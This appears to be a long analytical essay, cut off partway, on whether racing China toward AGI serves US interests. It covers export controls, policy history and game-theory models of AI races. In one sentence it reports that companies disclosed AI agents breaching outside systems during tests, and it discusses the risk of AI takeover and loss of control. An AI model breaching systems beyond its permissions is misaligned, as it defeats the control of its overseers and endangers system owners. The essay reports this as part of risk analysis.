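# Whether racing China on AI is in the American national interest

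## The case for racing and the claims it rests on

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Many American officials, executives and analysts believe the United States must develop these models as fast as it can, because China will otherwise get ahead. Racing, in this sense, means putting the speed of one's own frontier development before other aims because a rival might get there first.

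The goal of the race is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work. Some advocates look beyond it to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Definitions vary, so people who agree that there is a race to AGI may have different goals in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary office worker.

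The main physical ingredient is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, which in practice means advanced chips. American companies design the best of these, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the manufacturing and machinery. This lets Washington use export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, as it has done broadly since October 2022. The debate also often refers to distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, often a rival's, and to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models. Chinese companies have released many open-weight models.

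### How the call to race grew

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready to compete in the AI era. It called for much more federal research funding and for keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. People could support this program for the sake of national competitiveness without believing in superintelligence.

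Company leaders meanwhile began to cite China in arguments about regulation. Mateusz gives two examples in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. In 2021, Schmidt remarked that regulation was not stopping anything in China. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned senators that regulation might slow American industry enough for China to move faster, though his testimony otherwise favored regulation. Speakers in those years seldom made clear whether they meant a contest for world domination or ordinary commercial rivalry.

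Two essays from 2024 made the case for racing much less ambiguous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in "Situational Awareness" that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world depended on who got it. In "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it as leverage, partly through military superiority and partly by sharing the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei described how the winner would use its lead, but as Mateusz points out, most advocates argue only for developing powerful AI first.

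In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission is a congressional body that dates from the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. It publishes recommendations every year, and a Republican and a Democrat chair each of its hearings together, as Mike Kuiken, one of its members, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave a more modest example than the program's name suggests of what government and industry might do together, ThePrint reported, which was to speed up permits for data centers. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commissioners had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the United States.

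The Trump administration took up the language in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. By then, companies also routinely used the argument in their lobbying.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, restated the case in more careful terms and described two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation by Chinese laboratories and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies, which locks in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does none of this, and Chinese developers catch up or overtake. A lead here means the number of months it takes one country to match the other's best models. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time to be several months or more, and stressed the uncertainty.

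Then the people who had been making this argument split over it. In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to deliberately slow frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work could keep up. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the essay followed an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over existential risk and came in the same month that companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems during tests. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and it paused the training of its most capable models.

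President Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax", but at the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of the leading companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson stood with them at the press briefing outside the White House. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress complained that the Commerce Department was doing too little to stop the diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

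The administration also resists rules less than its rhetoric suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models that the administration had put in place by October without publishing the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This system restrains the industry somewhat, because the government decides privately which models may go ahead.

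### What became of the Manhattan Project proposal

The Commission did not keep AGI at the center of its advice. Its flagship technology proposal in 2025 was a quantum computing initiative, though the commissioners still tied leadership in AI to control over the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has ten chapters, and none has AGI in its title. One covers China's attempt to control the whole "AI stack", from the silicon wafer to the model's parameters, and another covers data.

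Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the commission's annual report on China, describes AI proposals that concern Chinese open-weight models inside the United States. The commissioners want independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations before anyone uses such models in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. They also want vendors to disclose where a model came from. On chips, they would require exporters to certify that a sale to China does not use up manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American AI needs.

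The AI and chip proposals in that summary do not include a Manhattan Project for AGI. The summary describes only some of the 30 recommendations, so it does not prove that the Commission has dropped the idea, but a journalist writing an article with a headline about AI and chips would probably have mentioned a national program to build AGI. Most likely, the 2024 call is no longer a leading recommendation, and the Commission now gives more attention to keeping chips away from China and Chinese models out of sensitive American systems.

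Other parts of Congress shifted in the same way that month. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. The danger is that American firms will come to depend on Chinese models, which they adopt because the models cost little, are easy to customize and perform close to the frontier. The committee found no American open-weight alternative at the price and quality customers want. Building AGI first would not directly reduce this dependence.

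*Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models reduce the compute a factory needs to put AI to use. China can therefore gather proprietary industrial data at scale, and gain from it, even if American controls on training compute succeed. According to UA.News, the November report credits those same controls with keeping the gap in computing power wide. The two findings are compatible, but the report's is about who trains the best model, while the paper's is about who gets the most out of good ones.

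### Two levers, four positions

A country can move further ahead of a rival by speeding itself up or by slowing the rival down. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the racing view implies that a country should accept no rules or voluntary limits that would slow its own frontier development, and should also try to slow its competitor's. Advocates often pursue both approaches together, but either can work without the other.

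The second lever, export controls, changed in November 2026. The Commerce Department had found that Chinese companies could rent the chips they were unable to buy, through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the department's new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds license requirements for several countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It drops a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced models, part of a Biden-era rule that the administration had already said it would not enforce. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China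 Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

Chip controls give the United States time, which the government can use to move faster or to be more cautious. They don't require American laboratories to skip tests or hurry releases. Rob Wiblin, who favors pacing AI development, supports stricter controls in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* because he thinks they would strengthen the American negotiating position if Washington ever sought an AI treaty with China. An administration can also reject limits at home and still treat chip sales as a concession to offer Beijing in negotiations. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe American policy in December 2026 as poised between that transactional approach and firm enforcement, with a muddled middle path more likely than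 either. Congress was leaning toward enforcement. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and a scandal at Nvidia had led to a bipartisan push for tighter controls in the year-end defense bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

With the levers apart, four positions come into view.

People who want to accelerate with few restraints strongly favor using the first lever but disagree among themselves about the second. The Action Plan and Trump's answer to the safety warnings are examples of this position. In this view, any rule that causes delay helps China, and whoever proposes the rule bears the burden of proof.

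Anthropic wants the United States to hold a lead over China in AI and use it to improve safety. It would keep that lead mainly by slowing China, through chip controls and action against distillation. It argues that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American lead is large. On this reading, the May paper and the September essay are consistent, since a lead improves safety only if someone is prepared to give up some of it. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its factual claims but does not refute its argument.

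Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing. They concede a lot to its advocates, and for much of their paper they grant that AGI is near and would give its owner overwhelming power. They still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the winner's, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

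The last group thinks there is no race to win. This can mean that China is not aiming for AGI, or that the contest has no finish line. On the first claim, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI", and that they pursue AI across the board, from chips to applications. Anthropic accepts the second claim but rejects the conclusions of both the first group and the fourth. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side will at some point have won for good, but it still wants the United States well ahead.

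### The argument, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI or something like it is feasible soon; that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; that national security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and that another actor is racing or likely to race. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

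Mateusz divides the case differently, into four theses of increasing strength. The theoretical thesis is that an AI that would give a superpower this kind of advantage is possible. The second is that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the one that has it. The practical thesis is that the United States can build it in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. The race thesis is that trying to build it remains the best option for the United States even after China, or an ally, reacts badly.

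The first scheme makes the rival's intentions explicit, which the second leaves largely in the background. The second insists on the difference between a good bet in isolation and a good bet in a world that answers back, and it separates what is possible from what the United States can do now. Put together, and with the steps that both leave implicit written in, the argument runs like this:

1. AI powerful enough to shift the balance between states is feasible, and near enough that present policy will affect who builds it first.
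2. Rivalry leaves no room for restraint. If the United States eased off, China would not, so restraint gives up ground and gets nothing back.
3. China is running for the same prize, or soon will be.
4. Speed keeps the United States ahead. What American developers gain by hurrying does not pass so quickly to Chinese ones that the effort is wasted.
5. A lead at the right moment turns into lasting power, at the extreme into a decisive strategic advantage.
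6. Americans would be far safer, richer and freer with that power in American or allied hands than in those of the Chinese Communist Party.
7. The costs of hurrying, including accidents, war and damage at home, are smaller than the expected cost of losing, and no other available policy does better.

Therefore the United States should put speed first.

The second premise, that China would race even if the United States held back, is distinct from the third, that China is racing now. China might be racing only because the United States is, in which case the third is true, the second is false, and American restraint would have some value. Or Chinese leaders might have no interest in AGI today but pursue it once they saw a chance to overtake an American industry that had slowed down. Advocates usually go straight to the claim that China will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present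 this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and then dispute that the real situation has that structure.

Two further arguments strengthen the advocates' case. If AI that does what its makers intend can cure diseases and raise growth, then each year of delay means more deaths and lower incomes, regardless of what China does. Slowing frontier development may also slow research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users and designers intend, because that research may depend on having frontier models to study and to use as research assistants. Both arguments bear on the seventh premise because they make the harm from haste look smaller relative to the harm from delay.

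The third argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. If this happens, a small lead could widen quickly and a few months could matter enormously, which would support both the fourth and fifth premises. In Anthropic's account, more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the advantage compounds as models take over more of the research. This is the best reason given for thinking that a lead in AI differs from a lead in a technology like solar panels. But it is a reason to have more compute than the rival, which a government could pursue by denying China chips while keeping its own safety rules. It therefore supports the second lever at least as well as the first.

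The case for racing rests on seven premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all seven are true is about one in five. An advocate can fairly reply that nobody waits for certainty before guarding against subjection by a hostile power, and that one in five is high enough to act on. But those who fear the race itself can make the same argument, because a modest chance that hurrying ends in a war, or in AI that no one controls, is also worth giving something up to avoid. Once both sides argue from small chances of terrible outcomes, most of the dispute is about the seventh premise.

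A milder version of the case does not need the fifth premise in its extreme form. The goal is only an edge: better cyber defenses, faster science, and American systems at the base of the world economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call this racing, because it has no finish line and a loser who can catch up has much less to fear. It still counts as racing on the broader definition, so long as speed comes before other aims. This version is easier to believe, but it justifies only smaller risks, because coming second would do less harm.

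### What counts as the national interest

Whether racing is in the national interest depends on how the United States would fare if it raced, compared with how it would fare under a specific alternative policy. Advocates tend to ask instead whether it would finish ahead of China. The answers can differ because, as Mateusz observes, a country can come out of an arms race with more power relative to its rival than it had at the start and still be worse off in absolute terms. In his example, if AI does not give anyone a decisive advantage, the two countries might end up facing each other as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War, better armed and in more danger, with the United States perhaps a little ahead.

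The United States is "worse off" here if it becomes less safe (from China, from war or from the AI systems themselves), less prosperous, or less governed by its own citizens. Self-government matters because a race can damage it from within. One danger Mateusz lists is that a successful AI project would leave effective power with a small group of officials and developers, and so erode the democracy it was meant to protect. The welfare of other countries counts only as far as it affects Americans. This standard is narrower than most moral philosophers would like, but it is fair because the case for racing is an appeal to self-interest.

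Being first still matters as a means to other goals. If the fifth premise holds in its strong form, the country in second place may lose both its safety and its self-government, so being first is close to the whole of the national interest. If the premise fails, first place is worth the security and income it brings, and a sensible government would spend on it in proportion to those benefits.

The case for racing depends just as much on the alternative it is compared with. There are three serious alternatives. The United States could keep a lead through chip controls and give up part of it to improve safety, American companies could agree on a pace among themselves while the controls stay in place, or the United States and China could reach an agreement that each side can check. Racing looks best when compared with a policy few people propose, in which the United States slows down alone,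 keeps selling chips to China and asks for nothing in return. Showing that racing is better than that policy does not show that it is better than the other three.

As a hypothetical example, suppose racing gives the United States an 80 percent chance of finishing first safely, a 10 percent chance of finishing second, and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries, while the alternative gives 72, 25 and 3 percent. Racing offers the better chance of finishing first, but the choice also depends on how bad the other outcomes are. Let *S* be the loss from finishing second and *C* the loss from catastrophe, and count finishing first as no loss. The expected loss is 0.10*S* + 0.10*C* under racing and 0.25*S* + 0.03*C* under the alternative. Racing is better only if 0.15*S* is greater than 0.07*C*, which means finishing second must be at least about 47 percent as bad as the catastrophe.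 Someone who expects second place to mean permanent subjection may well accept that, but someone who expects it to mean a smaller share of the world software market and some unpleasant years for American cyber defense should not.

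## Whether rivalry forces both sides to speed up

The strongest version of the claim that rivalry rules out restraint is that both governments might prefer a slower pace and still be unable to choose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable", since each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage to dispute it.

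### The prisoner's dilemma

Aschenbrenner's argument has the same form as the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the puzzle, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

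In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each country either races or holds back, and each outcome has a score for how good it is for the US and another for China. The table lists the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing alone, since it may then gain a decisive advantage. If China races, the United States scores 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing scores higher in both cases (game theorists say it "dominates"), so the United States doesn't need to predict what China will do. China faces the same scores, so both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

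The result is also stable, because neither country can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Trust doesn't help, because a country that fully trusted its rival to hold back would still do best by racing.

The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both race, and worst if it alone holds back. Anyone who denies that rivalry forces both sides to speed up has to dispute that order or argue that the real choice differs from the one in the table.

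Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that a race makes AI takeover, war and other catastrophes more likely, so they cut the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes mutual racing a worse outcome but doesn't change either country's best choice. Racing still scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. They then argue that the first country to build AGI may be unable to dominate the others, so they cut the lone racer's score from 4 to 3. A country whose rival holds back now does equally well whether or not it races, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

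That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because even after those two cuts racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 against 0). A government that even slightly suspected its rival might race would still race. It would have a reason for restraint only if racing alone scored below mutual restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make those cuts for the risk of catastrophe only when both countries race, although a country racing alone also runs some risk. They note in a footnote that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they don't pursue the point.

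### How much danger it takes to change the game

The following example uses invented numbers. It keeps the original scores and adds a catastrophe that leaves both countries at −10, whichever one causes it. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one country races, 2*q* if both do, and zero if neither does.

A lone racer gets 4 if all goes well and −10 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 4 − 14*q*. This beats the 3 from mutual restraint only if *q* is below 1/14, about 7 percent. If the rival is already racing, the expected payoff from joining in is 2(1 − 2*q*) − 20*q*, or 2 − 24*q*. The expected payoff from holding back is −10*q*, because the rival's race endangers both countries. Joining in is therefore better only if *q* is below 1/7, about 14 percent.

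Below 7 percent, then, the prisoner's dilemma survives and racing dominates. Above 14 percent holding back dominates, even against a rival that races, because a second racer adds more danger than it wins back in advantage. In between, each country does best by copying the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who settle for a rabbit each if they doubt one another. With *q* at 10 percent the scores are:

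| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **United States races** | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. Both countries prefer the second, but doubt about each other keeps them from it. The United States gains 0.4 by matching Chinese restraint and loses 0.6 by holding back alone, so it should hold back if it thinks China is at least 60 percent likely to do the same. The required confidence is 2 − 14*q*, which is 88 percent when *q* is 8 percent and 32 percent when *q* is 12 percent.

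A worse catastrophe lowers the thresholds. If it scores −100 instead of −10, racing stops dominating at a risk of about 1 percent. The forum post generalizes this point in reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator skeptical of AI safety arguments, who claims that mutual deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, a mutual pause scores zero, winning scores *W*, and losing control of the AI costs *D*. Building alone beats pausing only while the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent, roughly Ash's figure, if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

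That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to China. Fear of losing can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect what a country should do when its rival holds back. It does make misplaced trust more dangerous, so a government that expects defeat to mean subjection will want to be much surer of its rival before it slows down. A commenter on the post made a different objection, that leaders may value the prize differently from their citizens. For an aging official, fast progress could mean a hugely extended life instead of death.

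The claim that rivalry forces both sides to race is therefore partly a claim about risk, and its advocates rarely say how much risk they assume. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger of AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Those figures can't go straight into the formula, which uses only the danger that racing adds. Someone can consistently believe that AI is very dangerous at any speed and that the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, if they think racing makes AI only slightly more dangerous.

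### Whether caution helps when the rival races

Several researchers have built more detailed models since late 2024. They mostly agree that a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint possible. They disagree most sharply about what a country gains by being careful once its rival has stopped.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country on the normal path has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

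The left-hand side is the gain from accelerating alone, which is the increase in a country's odds of finishing first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and accelerating alone raises the odds of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. The gain is then 12, much less than the difference of 60 between first and second place. Even a large prize therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma only if accelerating also substantially improves a country's odds of winning.

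Abraham and colleagues also assume that one accelerating country creates the whole danger by itself. If China accelerates, American caution does not reduce the danger, so the best response is always to accelerate too. If the example above used the same assumption, with *q* instead of 2*q* when both race, it would have no upper threshold. No country would hold back alone, however great the danger, unless catastrophe were certain. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations and note that the strategies would change if a second racer added to the risk.

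Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most troubling version of the argument, using a similar assumption. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader takes most of its value, leaving a share *S* to the follower. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. Because this loss is the same for the leader and the follower, *D* cancels out when a country compares going first with going second, and a larger catastrophe gives neither country more reason to wait.

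Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both countries rush to deploy AI even though each expects to lose by it, and shows that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize would still be there. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. Ash also contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, saying that making AGI and "firing" it are the same action.

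The size of the disaster cancels out only because the model assumes that if one country waits, its rival will deploy at the same moment with the same odds of disaster. Tan acknowledges this and says that the model, unlike RAND's, describes a race already under way. If waiting might mean that nobody deploys for another year, the size of the disaster matters again. More time for safety research also makes a safe outcome more likely in Tan's equations. Even in the model, the probability of disaster doesn't cancel out, because the value that AGI must reach before a country rushes to deploy it, *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), rises as safety falls. So the model fits the last days of a race better than a decision about how fast to train the next few generations of AI.

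In one of Tan's extensions, which deserves more attention from critics of racing, a country that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry as the danger grows. The extra incentive equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of a safe result. It would apply to an American official who gives American laboratories a 90 percent chance of keeping control and Chinese ones 80 percent. This is probably the best argument for racing for someone who takes the dangers seriously. It fails if hurrying lowers the American laboratories' chance of keeping control by more than those ten points, and Chinese officials may likewise believe that their own AI would be safer.

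Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who favor racing but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear power, a race for it would threaten both countries with war, loss of control and the end of self-government at home, so both would rather not build it. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their model, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival 0. (Under the usual convention, their printed table reverses the last two scores, but the text is clear.) With these scores, a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only about 11 percent likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman therefore say an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

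That conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2. The hypothetical scores above required 60 percent confidence, and the theory gives no way to tell which numbers are closer to the truth. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that favors racing, in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10 is less than 20. But an agreement or good intelligence that cut the 20 percent to 5 would reverse the choice, even if everyone still thought the technology was just as dangerous.

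Apart from Tan's extension, all of these models treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and calculates how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, before each country prefers to pause. The temptation to sprint is greatest when the two are nearly level, and both tend to race. When one is well ahead, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

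Hawks warn of this outcome. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Their model partly supports this warning, but only in a middle range of cases. If losing control would do enough harm, the follower also prefers to pause, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harm it takes to make pausing worthwhile. The 15 percent figure is their own reading of expert surveys, which vary widely, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

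A second RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), analyzes a series of games and also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation. These papers show what follows if the danger is large, but they don't measure it, so a reader who thinks it is small can accept all their theorems and still want to race.

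### The suicide race and the government that doubts it

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a stronger claim than most of these models can support. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he responds to the proposal for an "entente" of democracies. He argues that the contest would be a "suicide race" in which both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line", unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He adds that an American bid for dominance would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would then cut corners on safety.

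If Tegmark is right, there is no dilemma. Each country would do far worse by racing alone than if both held back, so neither would want to finish first or be tempted to break an agreement. But taken literally, his claim requires catastrophe to be almost certain once anyone finishes. The case against racing doesn't require a risk that high. In the hypothetical example, a risk of 8 percent was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

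The hawkish reply is that governments act on what they believe, so one government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race, even if it is wrong. Suppose, in the same example, that Washington puts *q* at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 3 percent. On Beijing's estimate, racing is the better choice whatever Washington does, so China races. Washington would have preferred mutual restraint, but it would hold back alone only if it put the risk above 14 percent, so it races too.

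Roussel and colleagues accept that perceived risk drives decisions, but argue that it is rising. Much of their evidence consists of open letters and American opinion polls, which reveal little about how Beijing sees the risk. According to the forum post, Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell what that means. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and expect cooperation only if both come to believe that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

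The hawkish reply is a good objection to relying on Tegmark's argument alone, but it is a weaker argument for racing because it applies equally to the United States. The American president has called safety warnings a "hoax", so a worried official in Beijing has the same grounds for thinking restraint would be wasted. Chinese leaders can also change their minds. If their doubts about the danger make racing necessary, convincing them of it is in the American interest, and sharing evidence about how frontier models fail may do more for American security than finishing the next model a month earlier.

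### Time, degree and influence

In the table, each country moves only once, but a real contest would go on for years. In a repeated game, each player can hold back for as long as the other does, then race forever once the other races. Game theorists call this strategy a "grim trigger". It can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if both players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

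AGI complicates this because its arrival may end the game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each round has a fixed chance of passing without AGI, in which case both countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. If that chance is high, restraint can last, provided mutual restraint brings higher returns in each round than mutual acceleration. If the chance is low, AGI is likely to arrive soon, and the single large prize outweighs the threat of later punishment. An agreement should therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still looks distant, but governments may not take the danger seriously until AGI looks close.

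Countries can also choose a speed between racing at full speed and stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the best model gets ahead of safety, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to always race, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on expectations.

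In one of their intermediate cases, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. A race can thus continue even when each side would lose very little by slowing down alone and both would gain by slowing down together.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine secrecy, since companies often have better models in-house than they have released. If a rival's progress becomes visible only after a delay, a side that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. At intermediate risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short, so it depends partly on how well each country can monitor the other.

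They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but their pacing equilibrium doesn't carry over easily. In that equilibrium, the leader waits until the follower has raced to catch up, and then the two advance together. A company that cares about profit may accept a tie in return for survival, but Washington would find it much harder to accept one with Beijing. Anyone who values an American lead would be right to ask what would replace it.

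The score of zero for holding back alone also depends on policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prioritize resilience and the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If mutual racing scores only 1, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose, measures that raised the score for holding back alone from 0 to above 1 would make holding back the better response to a racing China. Export controls could also help raise that score by making China less likely to win while the United States held back.

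Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that American policy helps determine the rival's decision, which the argument for racing as a dominant strategy treats as fixed. If a country races, it convinces its rival that racing is necessary and may bring about the contest it feared. It could instead hold back and still offer cooperation or threaten to retaliate.

Suppose China would have a 10 percent chance of holding back if the United States raced. With the original scores, American restraint would be the better choice only if it raised that chance above 73 percent. Cutting the lone racer's score to 3 and the score for mutual racing to 1 lowers that threshold to 40 percent, even though racing still scores at least as well as restraint whatever China does.

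Both figures are a lot to expect from setting a good example. They are more plausible as the result of a bargain in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what the United States should do if China were certain to race no matter what, because they think no country is guaranteed to race. Whether they are right about China depends on what its leaders want from AI.

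## What China is trying to achieve

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and some say so openly. But the case for racing depends on whether the Chinese state intends to get AGI or superintelligence first and use it to dominate its rivals. If the state mainly wants better factories, a modern army and a large share of the world's software market, it is still a serious competitor, but Americans have less reason to take big risks to beat it.

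Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe its intentions directly, so analysts infer them from published plans, company leaders' statements, spending and military purchases.

### State plans

China uses national plans to direct the work of ministries and provinces, so the plans are good evidence of Beijing's public priorities, though they reveal little about anything it would rather keep secret. According to Chan, the 2017 national AI plan and the newer AI Plus initiative (often written AI+) both aim to get AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services.

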